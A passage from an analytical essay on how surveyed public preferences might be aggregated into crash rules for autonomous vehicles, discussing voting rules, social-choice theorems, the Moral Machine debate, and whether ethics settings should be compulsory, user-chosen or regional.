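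If the researchers had left out path C, the model would have put A first. Nobody prefers C to B, yet including C in the survey changes whether the car kills the jaywalker or its passenger. The 60 per cent could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer wrecking the parked car to path B. If they ranked the paths A, C, B, the Borda points would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. The researchers could also change the result when they prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues note that if researchers record only the majority's answer to each comparison before fitting the model, the Borda count becomes Copeland's rule, which selects A.

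B is not obviously the wrong choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, which critics say favours bland options. This tendency could be an advantage in a rule everyone has to live with, but researchers should choose it deliberately.

A Borda count can also differ from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two agree when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option, but can differ when a few people care far more about one option than the rest do. In their example, most students mildly prefer that a college-advice chatbot not mention a grant for low-income families, while a minority badly need to hear about it. A model fitted to these preferences leaves the grant out, although mentioning it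 would do more good on average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

One partial remedy is to fit a range of scores to each option instead of a single score. When researchers did this with a mix of chatbot ratings collected for two conflicting purposes, the options explained 53% of the variation in scores, down from 89% and 77% for the separate sets. A similar model of crash choices could help researchers detect disagreement about a path, even without a record of who gave which answer.

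### When a fitted model overrides everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that every option can have any score. The models in crash research instead calculate scores from weights on a few attributes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that such a model can fail even *Pareto optimality*, the requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, it should rank higher.

A simplified case shows how pooling people's answers can produce misleading weights. Suppose everyone gives a weight of +1 to each injury avoided. Sixty per cent care about nothing else, while 40 per cent also give −5 to each traffic rule the car breaks. In one dilemma, the car can avoid six injuries by breaking two rules. In another, it can avoid two injuries by breaking one rule. If everyone always chooses according to their weights, 60 per cent choose to break the rules in both dilemmas. To match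 that share, a logit model fitted to the pooled answers needs a utility difference of 0.41 in each dilemma. The only solution is about −0.2 for each injury avoided and +0.8 for each rule broken. These weights imply that people want more injuries and more lawbreaking, although nobody in the example wants either.

A careful researcher would notice the minus sign and add a card on which only the number of injuries varies, but the proof also covers cases in which researchers have everyone's answer to every possible pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the proof's construction, in which two of six options differ only by a tiny improvement that everybody wants. Because the software fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, it can get this pair wrong to fit the others better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm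 that makes fewer such errors but does not eliminate them.

Averaging individual weights, as in the voting-based system, avoids this failure. If every voter's weights give one path a higher score than another, the average weights do too. In the example, the average weight is +1 for each injury avoided and −2 for each rule broken. This is an advantage over the pooled logit, provided the individual models are accurate.

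### What Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some conflicts between reasonable requirements are unavoidable. His theorem concerns methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever those rankings happen to be. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
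- the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as the example of path C showed. Arrow called this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from the logit formula's property of the same name. The logit property means that once researchers have fixed the weights, adding path C to an emergency never changes how the car ranks A and B, but adding C to the survey can change the weights and therefore the order of A and B.

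An aggregated rule may still be possible under the theorem, and some methods may be better than others. Majority voting satisfies all the conditions when there are only two options. With more options, a method can avoid the theorem's result by using how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. The mean weight does this, since the average difference in utility between A and B does not depend on C. But it requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which the problem of scale makes difficult. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such impossibility results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for fitted preference models, and treats them as warnings that no method will have every desirable property.

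A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to favour averaging. Suppose that each person, and society as a whole, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose also that society prefers whatever everyone prefers, and is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anyone who accepts these conditions has a reason to add up utilities instead of counting votes.

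But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much each person's utility should count in the sum. In the 60/40 case, the raw weights add up to −0.6 and the equalised ones to +0.2. Both are weighted sums, so the theorem allows either, and the car may continue or swerve. The theorem also concerns utilities that describe how people choose between gambles, whereas researchers estimate logit weights mostly from choices between certain outcomes.

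Harsanyi's conditions also give society no reason to use a lottery for the sake of fairness. A society that ranks prospects by expected utility never prefers a lottery to the better of its two possible results, and if the results are equally good, it ranks a coin toss between them no higher than either one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might reasonably prefer the coin toss because it gives both sides a chance. A legislator who wants the 40 per cent to get their way some of the time for the reason Diamond gave has to reject Harsanyi's assumption that society should rank prospects by expected utility.

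## Whether public preferences can justify a rule

Every method of combining preferences assumes that the preferences ought to count. A legislator who imposes the resulting rule has to defend that assumption to the people the rule puts in more danger, such as the driver of the small car in Goodall's example.

### No agreed theory, and a say for those at risk

One defence of using public preferences is that there is no agreed moral theory to program into the car instead. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, illustrate this with the trolley problem. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, would divert the tram from five people towards one. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results, think diverting it is wrong. A strict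 egalitarian would presumably toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. An engineer who picks one of these theories imposes it on everyone who rejects it.

Moral philosophers can't easily claim to know better than the public. They also rely on intuitions about particular cases, and experiments have found that their judgments are swayed by how a case is framed. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers who listened only to philosophers would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

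This is a good argument against leaving everything to experts, but a weaker one for relying on surveys. Robinson (2023) points out in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that deep moral disagreement can extend to the methods for handling it, so people who disagree about killing may also disagree about whether a majority can settle the question. A respondent who believes that nobody may steer a car into a bystander will probably not change her mind on learning that 60 per cent of people would do it.

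A different argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not their views are right. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". Savulescu and colleagues add that laws in a liberal democracy get their legitimacy from the public's role in making them. In their view, a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour, although other reasons may outweigh this.

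But answering a survey gives people little say in a rule. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not have to hear the other side's arguments, and they cannot vote to overturn the result at the next election. Even if Habla and colleagues' representative sample accurately shows a legislator what Swedes want, the millions of Swedes who were not surveyed have had no part in the decision. The procedural argument therefore supports elections, hearings and consultations more directly than it supports a formula fitted to survey answers.

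### When individual errors cancel out

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) make the bolder claim that a crowd's moral judgement may be better than an individual's. They were responding to the worry that a machine taught by humans could never be morally better than its teachers. If each person makes different moral mistakes, the mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate".

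The classic basis for this hope is the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) sets out, the original theorem assumes that people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each person has the same chance of being right, which is more than half. Under these assumptions, the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) describes a "dark side" in which a larger group is more likely to be wrong if each person is right less than half the time.

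| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A shared bias can make a majority less reliable than a person picked at random, even when people are right more often than not. Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time on straightforward dilemmas but only 40 per cent of the time on misleading ones, where one victim looks more sympathetic than the other. If the two types are equally common, an individual is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority of a million people would be right about practically all the straightforward dilemmas and wrong about practically all the misleading ones, so it would be right only half the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) likewise warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can reverse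 the majority's advantage.

Shared moral biases have been common. Savulescu and colleagues mention beliefs about the inferiority of women, the superiority of white people and the proper treatment of heretics, some of which nearly everyone in a society once held. A survey of millions of people in such a society would have measured the prejudice precisely but not corrected for it.

The theorem also requires a correct answer, and people with different values may not be looking for the same one. In one of Robinson's examples, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, so their opinions are evidence about a fact. In another, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, so neither is mistaken and they need a compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because people cannot agree whether to treat opinions as evidence, look for a compromise or simply apply a moral theory.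 Robinson suggests choosing between these approaches by comparing their moral risks.

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people mildly favoured swerving and 40 per cent strongly objected. If there is a moral fact about whether the car should swerve, one group is wrong, and the size of each group might be evidence of which one. If the two groups simply care about different things, nobody has made an error that averaging could remove. The average is then a compromise, and its defenders have to show that it is fair.

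Supporters of error-cancelling can reply that a moral truth may exist even though nobody agrees on what it is. This is consistent, but they would also have to show that people are right more than half the time, which they cannot check without already knowing some of the right answers. Baum notes that claiming "better results" for a crowd requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. Anyone who supplies one is relying on a moral view chosen in advance, which the procedural justification was supposed to make unnecessary.

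Averaging over enough repeated answers removes most of the hesitation seen in the kidney experiments. This gives a better estimate of what people prefer, but their preferences may not be morally right. Conitzer and colleagues accept that people disagree about which considerations matter at all. One option they mention is to use only the values that everybody shares. A car following those values would probably spare a person before a dog, but it would have no instructions about age.

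### Why popularity may not be enough

The moral philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine survey "useless". Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote his objection that "majorities are not necessarily right" in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024). Harris compares the survey to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, literature and personal experience, and quick answers to something like a computer game can't replace it.

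*When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarises a related objection from Hubert Etienne. He argues that people decide moral questions by reasoning and debating, not by voting, and that adding up uninformed beliefs produces no reasoned knowledge. This is a fair criticism of a survey that gives respondents no chance to reason together, but it goes too far as a criticism of voting. Members of a parliament vote after debating because they often still disagree.

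Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that the fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Many philosophers call drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone the *naturalistic fallacy*. A designer could get from the fact that most people would spare the child to the moral conclusion that a car ought to spare the child by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly.

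Kim, Donaldson and Hooker give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair was polite because its designers trained it on polite pedestrians, which required them to know what good behaviour was. The designers of the Moral Machine similarly left race out of their dilemmas, which Kim et al. call an ethical choice in itself. The resulting weights do not describe a culture accurately, because they omit its racial bias, and nobody has examined whether the remaining preferences are any more defensible.

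Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also warn against confusing two meanings of "utility". For a classical utilitarian, utility is something valuable in itself, such as happiness. In a choice model, utility only describes what people choose, which may reflect prejudice. A car that maximises the average utility estimated by such a model may therefore do little for anyone's happiness.

The creators of the Moral Machine accept much of this. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they write that nobody should translate the survey's results directly into policy or code. They want the results to inform experts, who otherwise have to guess what the public wants. Experts who overrule the public would at least know what reaction to expect and what they need to explain. When experts cannot agree, they could use public preferences as a tiebreaker.

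Paulo and colleagues add that although a majority can be wrong, this doesn't show that it usually is. Individuals make mistakes too, including moral philosophers, whose intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's. Harris also appeals to the law, citing two shipwrecked sailors who were charged with murder in England in 1884 after killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Paulo and colleagues reply that parliaments can change laws within constitutional limits, and that the sailors acted in an immediate emergency, whereas vehicle regulators can plan ahead. But they accept that a majority shouldn't decide at the expense of an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70 per cent elderly votes on whether cars should save the elderly or the young.

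The reply that surveys only inform policy convincingly defends collecting the data, but not the more ambitious proposals described earlier, in which a car acts on a formula that researchers have fitted to people's answers. It also leaves a committee free to cite the survey results it agrees with and ignore the rest.

The tiebreaker is more definite. It avoids the naturalistic fallacy by adding a modest moral premise, that a government should choose the rule people prefer when several are morally acceptable. Few people would object to using this method to choose which side of the road to drive on. But the legislator still has to decide which rules are acceptable before consulting the survey.

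### Testing preferences against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method for deciding whether public preferences can justify a rule, called *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. It adapts an idea from John Rawls, who suggested that a person can justify her moral views by adjusting her judgements about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues start from the public's judgements instead. They also leave the moral theories unchanged, because they want to reach a policy and don't expect to settle the theoretical disputes.

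The process begins with screening. Researchers check that people's answers don't depend on their mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant changes in wording. They also make sure that respondents understand the choice, have time to think and represent the whole population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what they do. For example, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 per cent of those who receive the diagnosis do. (Women who decide to take the test may differ from those in the surveys, so even this comparison needs care.)

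A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public then compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A preference gains support if several theories justify it. If all or most reasonable theories count against it, the group drops it, however popular it is. The recommendation then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues apply these steps to the Moral Machine's preference for sparing the young. They consider the data robust because many thousands of people from each demographic group took part and the results were the same with and without written descriptions. This seems too generous, because the users selected themselves and the preference depends heavily on the available answers, as Bigman and Gray found. In their second study, 61.1 per cent of people wanted the car to ignore age when that was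 an option. Adding an answer is arguably a relevant change to the question, but a legislator should hesitate to treat the original result as the public's considered view.

If the preference passed the screening, the group would compare it with three theories. Kantians believe that human dignity forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit, so they reject distinctions by age. Utilitarians would usually spare the young, who have more life ahead of them. Contractualists reason from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which also seems to favour the young. But Savulescu and colleagues cite a study of scarce intensive care in which people chose the infant who would live longer only when the difference was large. If one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41, they tended to prefer a coin toss. On this reasoning, a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random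 between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | Reject | Accept | Accept if the age gap is large |
| More people over fewer | Reject, on a strict reading | Accept | Accept |
| Women over men | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Savulescu and colleagues conclude that cars should ignore people's sex. They also support saving the greater number, which two of the theories and 107 of the 109 people in the intensive care study favoured. They suggest that perhaps only large differences in age should count, but leave the matter to further research and deliberation. They admit that they have no set method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject.

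They also argue that public attitudes should count for more where there is reasonable moral disagreement. Age is such a case, so the method gives the survey more influence there, even though the survey's results on age depend on whether respondents can choose equal treatment.

The comparison also depends on which theories the group includes. Two of the three at least partly support an age preference. Adding a theory that gives everyone an equal chance would make it two of four, while counting two versions of utilitarianism separately would make it three of four. Savulescu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views, but this would count public opinion twice.

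Their method is more useful for finding preferences based on factual mistakes. In one survey, people consistently chose to save non-disabled people over disabled people, even if the disability was mild. Utilitarians might agree if disability greatly reduced well-being. But people are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. A choice model fitted to the survey would treat this preference like any other, whereas a deliberating group could ask what it is based on.

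### Political answers to moral disagreement

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that it is a mistake to ask which preferences are morally correct. In their view, a driver whose brakes fail faces the moral question of what one person should do given other people's interests, while a legislator who writes rules for all vehicles faces the political question of what a group should do given its ends and means. The legislator would still face the political question if philosophers discovered the correct moral theory, because other experts would reject it and she would have to decide how to handle their disagreement.

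Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues develop an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks that trolley cases treat a problem of social arrangements as one of individual conduct. According to Paulo and colleagues, Brändle and Schmidt similarly hold that people's moral preferences are so diverse, and so likely to remain so, that we should look for a political solution. These authors don't all agree on what would make a political solution acceptable.

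A fair procedure might justify the rule, since people could accept the procedure even when they dislike the result. Robinson quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. The rule could also be justified with reasons that people of different moral outlooks can accept, an approach political philosophers associate with Rawls. For example, a legislator could tell a homeless person that a car brakes earlier near crossings because pedestrians are easily hurt, but she could not expect him to accept that it will hit him because most survey users preferred to save an executive.

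Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues instead ask whether the rule serves the general ends of the political community. A community that wants to reduce traffic deaths might decide to protect pedestrians in most circumstances, because they are the weaker side. This wouldn't favour one part of society over another, they argue, because anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. In their view, survey answers are social facts that help legislators choose effective means but have no direct authority. They therefore reject Himmelreich's appeal to social choice, which they take to mean that individual preferences would determine the result. They prefer conferences where citizens talk to experts and consider the public good.

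The political approach explains how a rule could have authority over people who think it morally wrong. Citizens routinely accept tax laws they voted against, because they can argue against them, vote again and challenge them in court. The driver of the small car would have a better reason to accept a rule made through such a process than one made by averaging answers collected on a website.

But disagreement returns when the community has to rank its ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow that one community might put freedom above safety, as some do with guns, and they think discovering the ranking is mainly an empirical matter. If 55 per cent of citizens rank safety first and 45 per cent rank freedom first, it isn't clear that the community has a ranking to discover. A community's ends could also include favouring its majority. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that people can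 still criticise a politically successful rule on moral grounds, but a minority needs more protection than the right to criticise. Constitutional rights provide some of that protection, although writing them also requires moral judgement.

The argument about walking and driving doesn't apply equally to everyone either. Some people never travel by car, and a lorry driver spends far more time on the road than a pensioner. A rule whose benefits and burdens balance out over an average citizen's life may burden some of these people every day.

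### Whose preferences count

Even a perfectly fair procedure needs a list of participants. Baum divides the design of any system that follows society's ethical views into three decisions:

- *standing*, or whose views to include;
- *measurement*, or how to find out what those views are;
- *aggregation*, or how to combine them.

Designers have to make these decisions before the process starts. They can't put them to a vote among the participants, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. As Baum notes, women first gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere when men voted to give it to them.

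Baum illustrates standing with an ordinary journey. Driving faster gets a car's occupants to their destination sooner, but it uses more energy and harms almost everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the vehicle. If the car learns its default settings from its occupants, it ignores the wishes of the other people who breathe the polluted air.

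The choice of whose preferences to count can easily reverse a rule about crashes. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population intends to buy an autonomous car, and 80 per cent of these buyers want it to give priority to passengers. Only 30 per cent of everyone else agrees. A manufacturer that surveys buyers will find 80 per cent support for protecting passengers, but a legislator who surveys the whole population will find 45 per cent. A pedestrian bears the risk without the benefits of owning the car, so the argument that people should have a say in the risks they bear applies to her at least as strongly as to a buyer.

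Robinson's definition of who has standing includes people a vehicle might injure, their friends, and even people its decisions affect in subtler ways. That covers practically everyone, so the difficulty is deciding how much each person's view should count. Equal votes are simple, but they give someone who rarely goes out as much influence as a cyclist who rides in traffic every day.

Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population, but most surveys and elections leave them out because adults doubt their judgement. Baum thinks this may matter little if their parents have a say, since parents care about their children's interests. That seems reasonable for crash rules, although some children have no parents to speak for them. Future generations have no comparable group to speak for them, and they will have to live with the pollution that fast cars cause today.

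Savulescu and colleagues ask whether designers should use the preferences that are strongest worldwide or those strongest where the vehicle operates. They read the Moral Machine results as showing that users in the Eastern cluster cared more about sparing people who crossed lawfully than about sparing the young, so the two approaches could lead to different rules.

The usual defence of applying local law to visitors is weaker for a national rule that ranks people by age, because visitors can't protect themselves by learning the rule. They have no part in making ordinary traffic laws either, but a tourist who learns that she must wait for a green light can protect herself by waiting. Excluding foreigners from a survey would also be risky if it asked about nationality, because smaller studies have found that many people would save compatriots first.

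Baum also considers excluding people with cruel or antisocial views, such as those who might train cars to drive dangerously. Someone would have to define "antisocial", and definitions of it have changed greatly over time. If designers exclude anyone who favours saving executives over homeless people, they are screening preferences by moral content, as Savulescu and colleagues do, but less openly.

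### Moving the moral judgement

Seth Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by leaving them to society, because society has no single view until designers choose how to combine people's views. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) generalize this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They claim that combining people's opinions cannot replace moral judgement and only moves it, often to where it is harder to see.

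They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In *evaluation*, it identifies the morally relevant features of each option and uses them to compare the options. In *assessment*, it determines which options are permissible. In *decision*, it chooses one of the permissible options. Their example is a program that has to decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked, burned child. Suppose that removing it scores 3 points and keeping it scores 4. If any positive score makes an option permissible, the program may do either. If preserving history matters most, it has to keep the photograph. The scores don't determine which of these standards to use.

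Designers could ask the public for its views at any of these stages, and the choice of stage can change the rule. Suppose a car should swerve away from a child and hit an older person only if two things are true: a child's life has priority, and a car may be steered into someone who was out of danger. Three equal groups hold these views:

| Group | Does a child's life have priority? | May the car be steered into someone who was safe? | Should it swerve? |
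|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two designers could program the car differently and both truthfully claim to have followed the majority. Two thirds of people accept each condition, so a designer who asks about the conditions will make the car swerve. A designer who asks about the action will make it stay on course, because two thirds also oppose swerving.

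Baum and Slavkovik are right that surveys don't free designers from moral choices, such as whether to leave out race and who may respond. However, shifting the moral judgement from the rule itself to the procedure for choosing it can be worthwhile if people find the procedure easier to agree on. Citizens who will never agree about whether to spare the young may still agree that every adult should have one vote, that a court should be able to strike down a discriminatory rule, and that legislators should publish their reasons. A designer who wants this advantage must disclose whose views counted, what the survey asked and why she combined the answers as she did, so that people can object to those choices too.

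Seth Baum points out that designers who program a fixed moral theory instead of surveying the public must still decide who has standing, or who counts. An engineer who programs a car to minimise harm, for example, must decide whether to include harm to a dog in the road or to people who will live with the car's pollution fifty years from now.

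## One rule for all vehicles or several: arguments, law and practice

An *ethics setting* is the part of a vehicle's program that determines how it distributes harm or risk. Whoever writes one, whether from survey answers or from a moral theory, must also decide which vehicles it covers. A legislator could impose one setting on every vehicle, let each owner choose, or allow settings to differ between regions or groups with different values. In each case, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars bear part of the risk, usually without having chosen the setting.

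### Why owners might want a compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against letting owners choose their vehicles' ethical rules, because choices that make sense for each owner would leave all of them worse off. Their argument has the form of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had acted selfishly.

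Suppose two owners, A and B, can each set their car to protect its own passengers or to treat everyone impartially. Choosing self-protection makes an owner 1 unit safer and the other owner 3 units less safe. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B impartial | B self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| A impartial | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| A self-protective | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B is impartial, A gets 1 instead of 0 by protecting herself. If B is self-protective, A gets −2 instead of −3. B faces the same choice, so both protect themselves and each gets −2, though each would have got 0 if both had been impartial. The same happens in a large fleet. If a share s of owners are self-protective and the costs they impose fall evenly on everyone, a self-protective owner gets 1 − 3s and an impartial one gets −3s. An owner therefore always gets 1 more by being self-protective, even when all the others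 are too and everyone gets −2.

Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to prescribe a setting for all cars. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the maxim they propose for it: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

### What the game assumes

Owners have reason to want a compulsory setting only if self-protection harms other people more than it benefits the user. If it took only 0.5 from the other owner, two self-protective owners would each end at +0.5 and would have no reason to want one. When a car saves its one passenger by killing one pedestrian, the loss equals the gain. The loss exceeds the gain only when a car endangers more people than it protects, or when it spares its passenger a small risk by imposing a large one on someone else.

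The argument also requires owners to care mainly about themselves. If A minds each unit of B's loss a third as much as her own, the net value of self-protection to her is 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0. If she minds it more than that, she will choose the impartial setting whatever B does. Gogoll and Müller expect even moral owners to switch once they notice that selfish ones are taking advantage of them. But switching brings A the same gain and B the same loss whatever B chooses, so A will switch only if she cares less about people who don't return the favour, as many people probably do.

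The assumption that matters most to third parties is that the owners endanger each other. If all the harm instead fell on cyclists who own no car, two self-protective owners would end at +1 each and would have no self-interested reason to accept a compulsory setting. With these numbers, owners lose when they all choose self-protection only if more than a third of the harm falls on owners. This may well be true, since many owners also walk and cycle. But for someone who never travels by car, the argument for a compulsory setting is about fairness and not about a bargain between equals.

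The game also leaves out other remedies. If an owner had to pay for the harm she caused, self-protection would give her a payoff of 1 − 3 = −2, and she would choose the impartial setting without being forced to. The game also omits the decision to buy an automated car. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, warn that many people may refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting, which fits the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy.

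A hypothetical example shows how such refusals could lead to more deaths. Suppose 100 people a year would die in a region if everyone drove themselves, 20 if every car were automated and impartial, and 25 if every car were automated and self-protective. If half of all drivers accept impartial cars, 90 per cent accept self-protective ones, and deaths fall in proportion to the share of automated cars, 60 people a year would die if the impartial setting were compulsory and about 33 if cars were self-protective.

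Even if all its assumptions hold, the game supports a common rule but does not show that the rule should average people's preferences. Any rule that stops owners from gaining safety when others would lose more would raise their payoffs from −2 to 0. Parliament or a committee of engineers could write such a rule. Gogoll and Müller reach their own maxim by asking what self-interested people would agree to, which does not require a survey. The maxim leaves open whether a child's life counts for more than a pensioner's, and whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians.

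### Letting the user choose

Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" with three modes. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. Since real outcomes are uncertain, they also describe a continuous version. The user gives the passenger's life a weight w between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − w. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the path with the lower result.

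Their examples concern a car that can swerve, which endangers its passenger, or stay on course, which endangers a third party.

| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Third party's risk if it stays | Weighted risks | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Stays |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Stays |
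| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.020 and 0.01 | Stays |

An impartial car would swerve in all four cases. In the last one, the user's car kills someone for certain to spare her a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit how selfish a setting may be, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability. They also expect insurers to charge selfish users more. If the extra premium reflected the full harm to others, it would remove the incentive that creates the prisoner's dilemma.

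Their main argument for the knob is legal. The *state of necessity* is a defence for someone who causes harm to escape a serious danger that she did not create. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save her own life may be able to use it. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him. The knob lets the person whose life is at stake make the choice instead. But courts might not accept the defence when the danger to her was remote, as in the last row of the table.

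The philosopher Jason Millar gives a moral argument for user choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He calls the earlier case of the child in front of a tunnel the "tunnel problem" and regards it as an end-of-life decision for the occupant, who dies if the car swerves into the wall. Doctors don't impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on patients who refuse it, and in his view designers should not impose an answer to the tunnel problem either. For example, a very old driver might always choose to die to save a child. He accepts that asking users about every possible crash would be impractical, and would ask only about choices that are serious enough. *Advance Car-Crash Planning* (2021) develops a similar comparison with advance care planning, in which patients record their wishes before they become too ill to express them.

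The medical analogy works only if the occupant tells her car to hit the wall. She then risks her own life, as does a patient who refuses chemotherapy. An occupant who tells the car to continue is deciding about the child, who has not consented. Bracanović makes this objection with an everyday example. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza in return for wages, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that Bracanović's car avoids the back of a truck.

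Millar wants limits on user choice. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he thinks it would be absurd to allow a program that swerves only to avoid males. Someone then has to decide which choices are acceptable, so user choice still depends on a common rule. The knob also depends on one when the passenger is in no danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by. The setting then makes no difference, and Contissa and colleagues want every car to minimise deaths.

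Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, argues that the state should mandate default settings and allow users limited control. To meet the objection about third parties, the law could make the impartial setting a minimum and let users move only towards altruism, so that nobody could shift risk onto people outside the car. This rule would still need an exception for shared journeys, because a parent who chose the altruistic mode would also be choosing it for their child in the car.

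### No ethics setting at all

Bracanović rejects compulsory settings as well as personal ones. He argues that a state that programs cars to sacrifice one person for several uses that person merely as a means, and that a majority vote would not make this right. He thinks utilitarians should object too. They usually reject killing one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, partly because people would then fear hospitals. People could similarly come to fear streets if they knew that any car might select them to die. He therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another.

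He concedes that an impartial compulsory setting would save more lives. He considers a case in which cars without settings prevent 80 per cent of road deaths and settings would prevent the other 20 per cent, and he would still reject the settings. In a country with 3,000 road deaths a year, that would mean accepting 600 deaths a year to avoid programming a choice between people.

Bracanović's argument about fear is the weaker one, because it depends on how people would react, which he says he does not try to establish. People already share the road with drunk and tired drivers without much terror, and might feel safer among cars that kill fewer people. His objection to using people as means doesn't depend on their reactions, but it applies only to deliberate choices between lives. A car without an ethics setting still has to position itself between a cyclist and another car, and that position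 affects who gets hurt. His proposal would apply to every vehicle, so it is also a compulsory common rule, although writing it would not require a survey of preferences.

### Regional rules and rules for groups

The Moral Machine's creators believe that policymakers should at least be aware of national differences in moral preferences, so that people accept the rules. Paulo and colleagues mention a deeper reason to take local views seriously. If moral relativism is correct, the truth of a moral judgement depends on a group's beliefs and practices, so there may be no single right answer for all countries. They consider relativism more plausible than many people think.

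Regional rules reduce the number of people overruled only where regional majorities disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of people in one region favour a rule and 40 per cent do in another region of the same size. A single rule would follow the overall majority of 55 per cent and overrule the other 45. Separate rules would overrule 30 per cent in one region and 40 in the other, or 35 per cent overall. But if support were 80 and 70 per cent, both regions would adopt the same rule, and the same people would be overruled as under a single rule. The Moral Machine's national averages on age mostly fit this second case, with countries favouring the same side to different degrees.

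Regional rules are better for third parties than personal ones because, as with existing traffic law, most of the people a rule endangers can vote in the region that sets it. Visitors and children are the exceptions.

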